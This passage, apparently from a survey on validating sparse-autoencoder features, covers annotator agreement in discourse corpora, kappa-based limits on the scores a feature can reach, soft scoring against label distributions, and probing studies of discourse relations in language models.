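| PDTB 2 | sense | 94% (four broad classes), 84% (second level), 80% (third level) |
| GDTB | connective, mainly for implicit relations | kappa 0.79 |
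| GDTB | sense, mainly of implicit relations | kappa 0.83 (second level), 0.77 (third level) |
| TED talks | sense | 79% |
| Potsdam Commentary Corpus (German) | sense | kappa 0.74 |
| DiscoGeM | sense of implicit relations, third level | 60%, kappa 0.45 |

The RST-DT figures are averages over pairs drawn from six annotators whom Carlson, Marcu and Okurowski trained. Agreement is highest on spans, lower on the nucleus and lowest on the relation label. Demberg and colleagues print these figures as percentages, but they may be kappas, so it would be unwise to conclude from RST-DT's 72% and PDTB's 80% that PDTB's labels are more reliable. PDTB annotators could also choose a broader sense when they were unsure of the finer one, which made agreement easier.

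Small disagreements add up over a whole RST tree. Chistova (2024), in *End-to-End Argument Mining over Varying Rhetorical Structures*, cites a human F1 score of 55.0 out of 100 on RST-DT when the EDUs are given, counting a part of the tree as correct only if its span, nucleus and relation all match. A feature for concession doesn't have to reproduce a tree, so 55.0 understates how reliable the labels are for testing that feature. But the tree matters for relations between large blocks of text, because annotators who group the sentences differently won't be labelling the same pair of blocks.

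Annotators agree much more about connectives. In their study of RST parsing, Liu and colleagues had three annotators mark connectives in the 38 test documents of RST-DT, with two annotators per document. The average F1 between annotators was 95.2 for finding the connectives and 96.7 for linking a connective to a relation. Linking was easier than labelling relations from scratch because the relations were already in the tree, and the annotators only had to decide which one, if any, the connective signaled.

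GDTB's kappas for implicit relations are high, but they may overstate how often people would agree unaided. The nine people who corrected the test set had first trained together and settled their disagreements jointly, and they started from a software-generated draft. Their final labels stayed close to that draft, with a kappa of 0.91 on relations that had a single sense in both. The agreement figures come from eight test documents that two people annotated, and Liu and colleagues don't say whether both started from the same draft.

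A shared draft could raise agreement considerably. Suppose two people working unaided would agree with each other on 60% of relations, and each would also agree with the draft on 60%. If each accepts the draft without much thought on a random half of the relations, both will accept it on a quarter of them and so agree automatically there. Their overall agreement rises to 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 60% = 70%, although neither has become better at judging discourse.

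The crowd workers' kappa of 0.45 is much lower. Together with 60% raw agreement, it implies a chance agreement of about 27%. The crowd workers' figure and GDTB's both mostly concern implicit relations, so missing connectives cannot explain the gap. Training probably explains some of it, and the shared draft may explain some too, although the texts and label sets also differed. It is unclear how closely trained annotators would agree on the current labels, because according to Liu and colleagues, no comprehensive agreement figures exist for *Penn Discourse Treebank Version 3.0*.

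### Two schemes applied to the same articles

Agreement within a project shows how consistently annotators apply one set of guidelines. Comparing the annotations of articles that appear in both RST-DT and PDTB also shows how far two careful teams agree when they follow different guidelines.

Demberg and colleagues looked for each PDTB 2 relation's counterpart in the RST tree. Their program found the RST spans that best overlapped the two PDTB arguments, then took the lowest relation that had one span on each side. It excluded cases where following the nuclei down from that relation didn't lead to the PDTB arguments, since the two teams had probably labelled different links. This left 5,141 relations, or 76% of the total. The researchers checked 100 of the more complicated matches by hand and accepted 95.

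Their published counts make it possible to score the RST labels as if they were a feature and the PDTB labels were gold. F1 is the same if the roles are swapped. For cause, the calculation groups the RST labels for reason, result, consequence and argumentative explanation, and adds the evidence label for implicit relations.

| Category | PDTB 2 | RST-DT | Both | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause, explicit | 215 | 265 | 181 | 0.75 |
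| Cause, implicit | 499 | 467 | 174 | 0.36 |
| Concession, explicit | 132 | 182 | 53 | 0.34 |
| Contrast or concession, explicit | 665 | 633 | 544 | 0.84 |

These figures somewhat overstate agreement, because they leave out the relations that the program couldn't align, and because Demberg and colleagues kept whichever sense was closer to the RST label when PDTB gave a relation two senses.

Trained linguists reading the same sentences, with connectives to help them, reached an F1 of 0.34 on concession, which would look like a failure for an SAE feature. Most of the disagreement is about where contrast ends and concession begins. Merging the two categories, along with the related label "antithesis" in RST-DT, raises F1 to 0.84. These labels could therefore support a claim that a feature tracks "contrast or concession" much better than a claim that it tracks concession alone.

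Demberg and colleagues also looked at ambiguous connectives one at a time. The two schemes almost always agreed on whether "while" was temporal or contrastive. For "but", "although" and "however", they agreed on the choice between contrast and concession barely more often than chance, with a kappa below 0.1. So for these connectives, knowing which of the two labels one scheme uses barely helps predict which the other will use. The schemes define the labels differently, so the low agreement doesn't show that the annotators were guessing. Each team may have applied its own definition consistently.

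The instructions differ too. PDTB annotators have to supply a missing connective, which pushes them towards specific relations such as cause. RST annotators don't, and in RST-DT they very often used a broad label for additional elaboration. That label covers 168 of the 499 implicit relations labelled as cause in PDTB 2. Demberg and colleagues couldn't tell whether RST annotators had missed causal links because no word marked them, or whether inserting "because" had made PDTB annotators see a stronger link.

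Two different labels for the same relation can both be right. Consider "Exports are recovering. Car sales to Japan doubled last year." The second sentence gives an example of the recovery and is also evidence for it. Of 92 implicit relations labeled as evidence in RST-DT, 29 are labeled in PDTB 2 as instantiation (its term for giving an example), 28 as restatement and only 12 as cause. A feature for evidence could score badly against PDTB just because the two corpora label the same relations differently.

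Differences in segmentation explain only part of the mismatch. Demberg and colleagues describe an earlier comparison in which Rehbein, Scholman and Demberg segmented spoken texts once, then labelled every relation under both PDTB 3 and the Cognitive approach to Coherence Relations. About 30% of the relations labelled as examples, specifications or restatements under PDTB 3 were labelled as causal under the other scheme.

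Even two versions of the same scheme can label the same relations differently. Of RST-DT's 182 explicit concessions, 53 (29%) have the label concession in PDTB 2. Costa, Sheikh and Kosseim later aligned RST-DT with PDTB 3, and *Automatic Alignment of Discourse Relations of Different Discourse Annotation Frameworks* (Fu, 2024) reports the corresponding figure from their results as 88%. In PDTB 3, 61% of RST-DT's contrasts also have the label concession. This suggests that the newer version applies "concession" to much of what the older one called contrast. A concession feature's score could therefore change greatly between releases even if the feature and the articles stayed the same.

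Fu tried to align the RST and PDTB schemes without matching passages. Fu trained a classifier on each corpus, learned a vector for every relation label, and treated labels with similar vectors as equivalent. Among explicit relations, the two schemes' labels for cause had a similarity of 0.40, and those for condition 0.39. RST's contrast class, which includes concession, was about equally close to PDTB's concession (0.25) and contrast (0.24). Some matches were implausible, such as PDTB's contrast with RST's summary (0.35).

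To test the alignment, Fu gave RST labels to 14,964 explicit PDTB relations and added them to the training data of an RST classifier. The classifier's F1 was 48.0 out of 100, compared with 48.7 without the extra data. When the labels were converted with the alignment by Costa and colleagues instead, F1 was 47.0. Neither conversion improved the classifier, so a researcher who wants more examples of a rare relation shouldn't simply pool the two corpora. Fu's vectors also come from fine-tuned language models, so they reflect what those models learn from the texts as well as how the annotators used the labels.

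### The highest score a feature can reach

A feature can agree with one annotator better than two annotators agree with each other. If the two annotators agree with a kappa of 0.77, for example, a feature could score higher against one of them, because comparing two annotators involves two sets of errors, while comparing a perfect feature with one annotator involves only one.

In the earlier example of two lists of concessions, suppose that 100 of the 1,000 relations really are concessions, and that each annotator finds 77 of them and wrongly marks 23 other relations. If their errors are independent, their lists will share about 59 true concessions (77% of 77) and about one mistake. That gives the 60 shared relations in the example, so one annotator's F1 against the other is 0.60. A feature that fires on exactly the 100 true concessions shares 77 with each annotator, so its F1 against either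 is 0.77.

The general result is simplest for correlations. Let $T$ be 1 for a true concession and 0 otherwise, and let $A$ and $B$ be the two annotators' labels in the same form. Let $s$ be the probability that an annotator marks a true concession minus the probability that they mark anything else. If the annotators have the same error rates and err independently, then

$$\mathrm{cov}(A,T) = s\,\mathrm{var}(T), \qquad \mathrm{cov}(A,B) = s^2\,\mathrm{var}(T)$$

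Dividing each covariance by the relevant standard deviations gives

$$\mathrm{corr}(A,B) = \mathrm{corr}(A,T)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathrm{corr}(A,T) = \sqrt{\mathrm{corr}(A,B)}$$

When two annotators use a yes-or-no label equally often, their kappa equals their correlation. A feature that matches the true category exactly therefore has a correlation of $\sqrt{\kappa}$ with either annotator. That correlation is 0.88 for GDTB's kappa of 0.77 and 0.67 for the crowd workers' kappa of 0.45.

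Those two kappas are calculated over all the relation labels, so they are only a rough guide to any one label. Annotators may agree very well about condition, which "if" usually marks, and poorly about concession. A researcher with access to the double annotations should calculate kappa for the relation in question against all other labels combined.

Dividing a feature's correlation with one annotator's labels by $\sqrt{\kappa}$ estimates its correlation with the true category. A correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.34 if kappa is 0.77, and 0.45 if kappa is 0.45. Noisy labels can explain a modest shortfall, but a feature that misses most implicit concessions still isn't a good one.

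In RST parsing, a system can match the human score without being very good at understanding text. *Bridging Discourse Treebanks with a Unified Rhetorical Structure Parser* (Chistova, 2025) reports a parser that scores 55.2 on RST-DT when given the EDUs, compared with 55.0 for humans. A parser trained on thousands of labels from a corpus can learn the labeling habits in that corpus, while a second annotator has their own. The two scores may also come from different texts. Only five of RST-DT's 53 doubly annotated documents are in the test set, so a human score from those 53 would mostly cover articles outside it.

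### Where the calculation fails

The calculation assumes that there is one true answer and that annotators miss it independently. Both assumptions can fail in discourse annotation.

Annotators may share a bias. In an extreme case, they might label concession by looking only for "but", apart from some independent slips. Their kappa could still be 0.77. A feature that detects "but" would then have a correlation of 0.88 with either annotator's labels. If true concession has a correlation of 0.6 with the presence of the word, a perfect concession feature would reach only 0.6 × 0.88 = 0.53. The wrong feature would score higher, and the high kappa would make the labels look trustworthy.

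Real annotators don't behave this crudely, but they could develop common habits by training together, starting from the same draft or following an instruction to insert connectives. Calculating kappa separately for each ambiguous connective is one way to look for a bias towards connectives. If annotators agree well overall but can't agree on which uses of "but" are concessions, the overall figure mostly reflects their ability to recognize the word. The kappa below 0.1 that Demberg and colleagues found may indicate a similar problem, although it compares two schemes rather than two people using the same one.

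The other problem is that a passage can have two valid readings. Suppose 100 of 1,000 relations have a valid causal reading, but 60 of these can equally well be read as elaborations. Annotators must choose one label, and they choose cause half the time for these 60, so each annotator marks about 70 relations as causal. Both mark the 40 clear ones and about 15 of the ambiguous ones, which gives a kappa of 0.77. According to the formula, a perfect feature should have a correlation of 0.88 with either annotator. A feature that fires on all 100 valid causal readings reaches only 0.82, and 30 of those firings count as false alarms.

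The square root of kappa is still useful in both cases, but it means something different. If annotators come from the same pool and work separately, no feature computed from the text can have a higher correlation with one of them than $\sqrt{\kappa}$. A feature reaches this limit if its strength equals the share of annotators who would apply the label. In the two-readings example, that feature would have a strength of 1 on the clear causes, 0.5 on the ambiguous ones and 0 elsewhere. In the shared-bias example, it would be the detector for "but". A score near the limit is evidence that a feature predicts annotators' labels, but it doesn't show whether those labels are correct.

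### Disagreement as information

Some linguists object to treating disagreement as error. Chistova's work on argument mining assumes that RST doesn't imply a single reading of a text. The distractors described earlier support this view, since most of those checked matched a relation that a second annotator had chosen. If a competent reader could arrive at either reading, a single gold label records only one of them.

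DiscoGeM supports this view best, because its ten labels per relation can show whether opinions are split. Scholman and colleagues compared several ways of combining the labels. They found that a significant proportion of the relations were ambiguous, and that a probability distribution over labels captured the workers' interpretations better than a single label. For example, if six workers choose concession, three choose contrast and one chooses conjunction, the distribution is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

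However, some disagreement is error. *Design Choices in Crowdsourcing Discourse Relation Annotations* compared workers' labels for implicit relations with gold labels in three studies. Labels from workers who were neither selected nor trained fell well short of the gold labels. Selecting and training workers improved the labels, and selection alone worked about as well as training but cost less. If choosing different workers changes the labels this much, the distribution of labels from an unselected crowd partly reflects carelessness or misunderstanding.

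A researcher can check how much of the distribution would recur with other workers by splitting the ten workers into two groups of five and comparing the groups' distributions for each relation. If both groups are split between concession and contrast on a passage, the passage is probably ambiguous. Careless answers are more likely to scatter over many labels. This check can't detect a misunderstanding that most of the workers share.

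Averaging over workers also raises the highest score a feature can reach. Suppose 0.45 is the kappa between individual workers for the label in question. The highest possible correlation between a feature and the share of $k$ workers who chose the label is

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\kappa}{1 + (k-1)\kappa}}$$

For one worker this gives 0.67, as before, and for ten it gives 0.94, which is higher than the 0.88 for a single expert whose kappa with colleagues is 0.77. Ten crowd workers can therefore provide a more precise target than one expert, but it reflects how the crowd reads the passages, including any bias its members share.

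### Scoring against a distribution

The simplest way to use the shares is to correlate them with the feature's strength. The correlation is high for a feature that fires weakly where readers are split and strongly where they agree. But a useful feature could instead fire at full strength whenever concession is one possible reading, so it's worth plotting the strengths against the shares before relying on the correlation alone.

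Precision and recall have soft versions too. If $q_i$ is the share of annotators who chose concession for relation $i$, and $f_i$ is 1 if the feature fires on it and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{soft precision} = \frac{\sum_i f_i q_i}{\sum_i f_i}, \qquad \text{soft recall} = \frac{\sum_i f_i q_i}{\sum_i q_i}$$

Soft precision counts a feature's firing as 0.6 of a hit if six of ten workers called the relation a concession. A majority vote would count that firing as a whole hit, and would count a firing on a relation with only four votes as a false alarm. Any feature that fires on ambiguous relations will have a soft precision below 1, so its score needs to be compared with a human's. The researcher can set one worker aside, treat that worker's labels as the feature's firings, and score them against the other nine workers' labels.

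For a probe, which outputs a probability, a natural choice is cross-entropy:

$$-\left[q \ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of concession, and a lower cross-entropy is better. When six of ten workers chose concession, a prediction of 0.6 has a cross-entropy of 0.67, and a prediction of 0.95 has a cross-entropy of 1.23. With a single gold label of concession instead of the votes, the order reverses, and the cross-entropy is 0.51 for the prediction of 0.6 and 0.05 for the prediction of 0.95. To score an SAE feature this way, the researcher must first convert its activation strengths to probabilities, for instance by fitting a logistic curve on separate documents.

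It also helps to know which labels annotators confuse. Liu and colleagues mention that the team behind a later version of DiscoGeM recommends publishing confusion matrices, which show how often one annotator chose each label when another chose a different one. If a concession feature's false positives are mostly contrasts, it makes the same mistakes as people, or perhaps its boundary between the two relations is different. If they are mostly elaborations, disagreement over labels is a less likely explanation.

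DiscoGeM suits these tests because all its relations are implicit, so a feature can't score well just by detecting connectives. It is also about four times the size of GDTB's corrected test set. *DiscoGeM 2.0* adds German, French and Czech, again with ten labels per relation, and includes both original and translated texts. A researcher could use it to check whether a feature responds to the same relation in different languages. But DiscoGeM's relations all hold between sentences, so it can't be used to test features on the many concessions and causes that writers express within a single sentence.

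Most corpora don't have ten labels per relation, so the practical options for RST-DT and PDTB are cruder. One option, which Demberg and colleagues raise for relation classifiers, is to accept either scheme's label as correct. This avoids penalizing a feature for matching only one of two valid readings, but it also makes chance hits more likely, so the baselines must be scored the same way. Another is to test only on relations where the schemes agree. Those labels are more trustworthy, but the cases are probably easier than average and there are few of them. For explicit concession, the alignment with PDTB 2 leaves 53 cases.

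## Probing studies of the discourse information a model holds

A feature described as "concession" can score badly even if the annotators were careful and the SAE is good, because the model's activations at the layer the SAE was trained on may contain no information about concession. Researchers check this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the gold labels from the activations.

### How to train a probe and read its accuracy

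The researcher runs annotated text through the model and saves the activation vector at a chosen layer and token, such as the last token of each relation's later unit. The model itself doesn't change. For a single label such as concession, the simplest probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector $x$ and turns it into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Training a linear probe adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until $p$ is high for concessions and low for everything else. A more powerful probe has a layer of hidden units between input and output, which lets it combine its inputs in ways that a weighted sum can't.

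A probe's accuracy is evidence that a model holds discourse information only if it is measured on new documents. A linear probe needs 4,096 weights to read a vector of 4,096 numbers, and a probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit its training labels perfectly, even if they are random. The accuracy must also be higher than always guessing the most common label would give.

If a probe passes both tests, the activations contain information that helps predict the relation, but the probe may have computed part of the relation itself. Suppose the activations record only whether each of two sentences is good news (+1) or bad news (−1), and a passage is a concession whenever the two differ. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, but a probe with hidden units can learn to compare the signs and classify all four correctly, even though the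 model never compared the sentences.

### Early studies

*Evaluation Benchmarks and Learning Criteria for Discourse-Aware Sentence Representations* (Chen, Chu and Gimpel, 2019) introduced DiscoEval, which has seven groups of probing tasks. In the PDTB tasks, a linear probe predicts the sense of the relation between two neighbouring sentences. The researchers deleted the connective from explicit relations. Using BERT-Large vectors, the probe chose the right sense for 44.3% of explicit relations and 43.6% of implicit ones, so explicit relations without their connectives were about as hard as implicit ones.

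BERT processed the two sentences separately, so it can't have represented the relation between them. The probe received both sentence vectors, their product and their absolute difference. The product lets even a linear probe compare the sentences on whether they report good news. The scores therefore measure how much the sentence vectors help the probe work out a relation.

Two other DiscoEval results show how much accuracy can depend on the probe and on shortcuts. One task was to detect whether one of six sentences had been replaced with a sentence from another text. Using the same sentence vectors, a classifier without hidden units scored 52.0%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and one with 2,000 hidden units scored 61.0%. Another task was to find the original position of a sentence that had been moved to the front of a group of five. Guessing would score 20%, a probe given only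 the moved sentence scored 43.2%, and one given all five sentences scored 47.3%, so most of the accuracy above chance did not require comparing sentences.

In *Examining the rhetorical capacities of neural language models*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2020) tried to predict 24 properties of a document's RST tree, such as its average depth and how many relations of each type it contains. Because RST-DT is small, they added 40,833 film reviews and labelled them with an automatic parser. They reported that the best parsers at the time labelled relations with an accuracy slightly above 60%, so a probe trained on the reviews was partly learning to predict the parser's mistakes.

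BERT and related models did best. GPT-2, which processes text from left to right, did worse than a baseline that gave each word a fixed random vector, at least when the researchers averaged GPT-2's layers. They suggest that GPT-2 did worse because it has no access to later text. But GPT-2's activations surely still identify the words, so the probe must have failed to extract information that was there. The random vectors did fairly well, with an error of 0.72, where always guessing the average would score about 1. Word choice and document length could explain this, since longer reviews contain more relations of every kind.

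*Evaluating Discourse in Structured Text Representations* (Ferracane et al., 2019) examines a text classifier that builds a tree over a document's sentences. The classifier's designers had compared these trees to RST trees. Ferracane and colleagues found that many were "vacuous", meaning that one sentence near the beginning or end was the root and every other sentence was attached directly to it. For Yelp reviews, 73% of the trees were vacuous. The root sentences contained many words that indicated the correct label, such as "star" and "rating" in the reviews and "oppose" in congressional debates. Even on the task with the fewest vacuous trees, the average height was 4.0, compared with 25.1 for trees from an RST parser. Removing the tree-building step for documents made no difference to accuracy on three of the five tasks, improved it on one and reduced it on one.

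Huber and Carenini (2022), in *Towards Understanding Large-Scale Discourse Structures in Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models*, built discourse trees from attention heads, the components of a model that determine how much each token draws on the others. For each head in BERT and a similar general-purpose model, BART, they averaged the attention between every pair of EDUs and used a standard algorithm to build the tree that best fitted those averages. They trained no classifier on relation labels, so the results don't depend on what a probe learned. The best heads produced trees much closer to the gold trees than simple baselines did, and largely the same heads did well after the models were fine-tuned for different tasks. The method recovers the shape of the tree but not the relation labels.

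### Twenty-three models and one set of labels

Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest probing study of discourse relations, *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*. They used about 224,000 relations from the 2023 DISRPT collection, in 13 languages and four frameworks (RST, PDTB, SDRT and a simpler scheme called discourse dependencies). To train one probe on all the data, they mapped every framework's labels to 17 classes in five groups.

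| Group | Classes |
|---|---|
| Temporal | temporal |
| Structuring | structuring (lists, alternatives, headings) |
| Thematic | framing, attribution, mode, reformulation, comparison, elaboration |
| Causal-argumentative | causal, adversative, explanation, evaluation, contingency, enablement |
| Topic management | topic change, topic comment, topic adjustment |

Contingency here means conditions, and enablement means purposes and goals. The adversative class combines contrast with concession. This is reasonable because RST-DT and PDTB 2 agree poorly on the boundary between them, but a good score on this class doesn't show how well a probe identifies concession in particular. The set that Braud and colleagues created for the 2025 competition also has 17 labels, but it separates contrast from concession, so results on the two sets aren't directly comparable.

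The mapping could also let a probe improve its score by recognizing which corpus a passage comes from. PDTB relations in which "and" simply adds information count as topic change, while similar RST relations, such as lists, count as structuring. Attribution (who said something) appears in RST corpora but not in PDTB ones. In *DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) deliberately give their competition-winning relation classifier the language, corpus and framework as part of its input, because the same label can mean slightly different things in different corpora.

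Eichin and colleagues probed attention weights instead of activation vectors. They argue that attention is the only route by which one token can influence the processing of another, so any use of discourse relations has to involve it. For each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$, they took the largest weight that any token in the second unit, $U_2$, gives to any token in the first, $U_1$:

$$c_{\ell h} = \max_{i \in U_2,\; j \in U_1} A^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}$$

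They also took the largest weight within each unit, which gave three numbers per head. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads would give 3,072 numbers. Their probe had 512 hidden units, so it would need about 1.6 million weights for an input of this size, while a linear probe would need about 52,000.

The 23 models had between 0.5 and 73 billion parameters. The table shows a selection of the results, with accuracy averaged over the datasets.

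| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on BLOOM 7B | 43.8% |
| Probe on Llama 3.2 3B | 49.1% |
| Probe on Phi-4 (14.7B) | 51.6% |
| Probe on Qwen 2.5 14B | 54.5% |
| Probe on Qwen 2.5 72B | 56.9% |
| Probe on Aya-23 35B | 58.2% |
| DisCoDisCo, one model for all datasets | 47.9% |
| DisCoDisCo, one model per dataset | 65.7% |

The reference system, DisCoDisCo, is a language model fine-tuned to classify relations, and it won the 2021 competition. The versions of it trained on one dataset each did much better than any probe. A probe on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model beat the version trained on all the datasets together, and the best probe beat that version by 10.3 points. This is less impressive than it would otherwise be, because DisCoDisCo evidently performed poorly when trained on the combined datasets.

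Probes generally performed better on larger models and on models with multilingual training. Probes on Phi-4, which supports only English, did worse than those on a Qwen model of the same size. For Aya-23 35B, a probe trained only on English relations reached 48.2% on Portuguese and 49% on Spanish. This transfer is some of the best evidence in the study that the probes detect more than patterns specific to one corpus. The probes could still be relying on connectives, though, since a multilingual model may process "but" and its Spanish equivalent in much the same way.

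Eichin and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each layer of Aya-23 35B. Accuracy rose quickly in the early layers and levelled off around layers 10 to 15. In later layers, it fell by 5 to 10% for Romance and Germanic languages and by almost 50% for Turkish and Thai, though for those two it recovered in the final layers. The researchers conclude that the model's treatment of discourse is most similar across languages in its middle layers.

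Among the finer classes that Eichin and colleagues plotted, adversative and enablement relations were the easiest for the probe, while evaluation and explanation stayed hard at every layer. They attribute the difficulty of explanation to the implicit reasoning it requires. The probe often confused elaboration with framing and explanation, and it labelled most comparisons as adversative, partly because some datasets don't separate similarities from differences. Connectives could account for some of the differences in difficulty, because they mark adversative relations far more often than evaluations. Less consistent annotation could also lower the scores of some classes. Separate results for explicit and implicit relations would help distinguish these possible causes.

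### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained the same probe on meaningless labels to find out how much of its accuracy comes from its own capacity to learn. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, with 45 tags such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag every time the word appeared. A probe can only learn these tags by memorizing them word by word. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

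| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good at the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have reached its score largely by memorizing words. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. In ELMo, a language model from 2018, the first layer had slightly higher linear-probe accuracy than the second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

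Other researchers have criticized the design of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same random tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that other tests had shown to be the most selective looked like the least selective on a control task. The paper questions the assumption that the activations contain no information about random tags, since they identify the word. Some of the control accuracy therefore comes from the activations rather than the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that relies on memorizing needs more bits, even if it becomes accurate.

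For discourse, the bigger problem is that random tags for words don't test whether a probe relies on connectives. A linear probe may be unable to memorize tags for thousands of words but easily learn what a few dozen connectives usually signal. It would then have high selectivity even if it only detected connectives. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore overstates what high selectivity shows by treating it as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property.

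A better control targets the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Success is more common for states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

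A discourse study could do the same with connectives. Suppose a test set has 600 relations with "but", of which 360 are concessions and 240 are contrasts, and 400 with "because", all of them causes. A probe that detects only the connective will predict "concession" for every "but" and "cause" for every "because", and so get 760 of 1,000 right. If the researcher shuffles the labels among relations that share a connective and retrains the probe, it will still get 760 right. Its selectivity is therefore zero, which shows that it relies on the connective. A probe that distinguishes the two uses of "but" will do better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The same method works for corpus, clause type or length. Eichin and colleagues report no control task, so it is unclear how much of their probes' accuracy comes from such cues.

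### From a probe to a feature

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the model's activation space, so a successful probe supplies a candidate feature. But the probe is trained to fit the annotations, and its direction may be a mixture of several others. A probe for concession could add together the directions for "but", "although" and negation. An SAE trained on the same activations might have a feature for each of these and none for concession.

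The information may also not lie along a single direction. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) studies how models track which entity in a text has which attribute, such as who is linked to which city. It finds that a small set of directions jointly encodes the entity and the type of relation. If a model stored discourse relations this way, with several directions encoding which units are linked and how, probes could recover concession even though no single feature represented it.

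A model may also hold information that it doesn't use. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) probed models for analogies in rhetoric and narrative, then prompted the same models about them. For complex analogies, the probes sometimes recovered information missing from the models' answers. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026), which concerns relations between word meanings, went beyond probing by changing SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B. This reliably changed a probe's output, but the paper makes no claim about the model's own output.

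The gap is wider still for Eichin and colleagues' results, because they come from attention weights rather than activations. A weight measures how much one token draws on another, but not what information passes between them or how the model stores it afterwards. Taking the largest weight also discards which tokens were involved. An attention probe can recover adversative relations, which is a reason to look for an adversative feature but doesn't establish that the activations contain one.

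To help validate an SAE, a probe has to use the same activations as the SAE, from the same layer and tokens. Training a second probe on the SAE's reconstruction shows whether the SAE preserved the information. The results can then explain why a feature failed to match the annotations:

| Probe on activations | Probe on reconstruction | Best single feature | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails | fails | fails | the category is a poor test for this layer |
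| succeeds | fails | fails | the SAE lost the information |
| succeeds | succeeds | fails | the information is spread over several features |
| succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | the feature is worth testing further |

If no probe can recover evaluation relations at layer 5, for example, the lack of an evaluation feature there does not indicate a flaw in the SAE. Including that category in an average over relations would make every SAE at that layer look worse than it is.

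Occasionally a single feature beats the probe. A linear probe at the same token could have learned the weights that a standard SAE's encoder uses for that feature, so if the feature does clearly better on new documents, the probe probably had too little data or poor training settings.

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. Before ruling out a category, a researcher should try a probe with a few hidden units, use more training examples and test several of the model's layers. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* found that the best layer for a relation was unstable, so a result from one layer may not hold for its neighbours. The result can also depend on which token is probed. *When Context Misleads* (2026) gave a Dutch version of GPT-2 sets of four nearly identical texts that differed in coherence. The activations for the four versions barely differed at the word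 that set up the link to the earlier context, such as "again". They separated only at a later word, where it became clear whether the text was coherent. A probe trained only at the earlier word would probably have failed, even though the model distinguished the texts later.

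## Studies that match individual features to linguistic categories

Probes can show that a layer contains discourse information, but a description such as "concession" is a claim about one feature, so the feature itself has to be tested. Several recent studies match SAE features to linguistic categories, but none of them uses the discourse corpora described above. Their categories come from sentences written for the purpose, automatic taggers, labels that came with the text, or the researchers' own reading.

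### Sentence pairs for 145 phenomena

In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) searched for features that match 145 linguistic phenomena, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese. They took the phenomena from textbooks, ranging from the past tense and the passive voice to metaphor, politeness and discourse markers. Each phenomenon has 50 pairs of sentences, in which one sentence contains the phenomenon and the other is a minimal edit that removes it. For the linking verb "be", for example, "My grandmother was a nurse" is paired with "My grandmother worked as a nurse". They ran the sentences through Llama 3.1 8B, with a separate SAE for each of its 32 layers.

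A feature counts as firing on a sentence if its strength reaches a threshold, which is the feature's median strength over the corpus. (Read literally, this rule makes a feature fire everywhere if it is zero on most sentences, so the actual code presumably differs a little.) Each feature then gets three scores:

- Sufficiency (PS): among pairs where the feature is off for the edited sentence, the share where it is on for the original.
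- Necessity (PN): among pairs where the feature is on for the original, the share where it is off for the edited sentence.
- Feature representation confidence (FRC): the harmonic mean of the two, $2 \cdot PS \cdot PN / (PS + PN)$.

Suppose a feature for the passive voice is on for both sentences in 5 of the 50 pairs, for only the passive sentence in 36, for only the edited sentence in 1, and for neither in 8. It is off for 44 edited sentences, and in 36 of those pairs it is on for the original, so PS is 36/44 = 0.82. It is on for 41 originals, so PN is 36/41 = 0.88. FRC is 0.85. Despite their names, the scores measure only how the feature responds to edits to the text, not whether the model needs the feature.

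Averaged over the phenomena at each linguistic level, the results were:

| Level | Chinese PS | Chinese PN | Chinese FRC | English PS | English PN | English FRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Syntax | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Semantics | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Pragmatics | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

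Syntax scored highest in both languages. Pragmatics, the level that includes discourse markers and turn-taking, scored about as well as semantics in English. To get these scores, Jing and colleagues ranked the features at each layer by FRC, had GPT-4o pick the relevant ones from the top ten, and averaged the scores of at most three. They don't report holding out any pairs, so selection raises all these scores by an unknown amount.

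For each phenomenon, people wrote five sentence pairs. DeepSeek-R1 (for Chinese) and an OpenAI model (for English) then expanded the five to 50, people edited the result, and volunteers who had built the dataset in one language reviewed the other. Language models therefore drafted about 90% of the pairs, which could introduce circularity. The review also missed some errors, since the guidelines require both sentences in a pair to be grammatical, but the published examples include "He was able to stable the situation" and "Have you seen blue notebook anywhere?"

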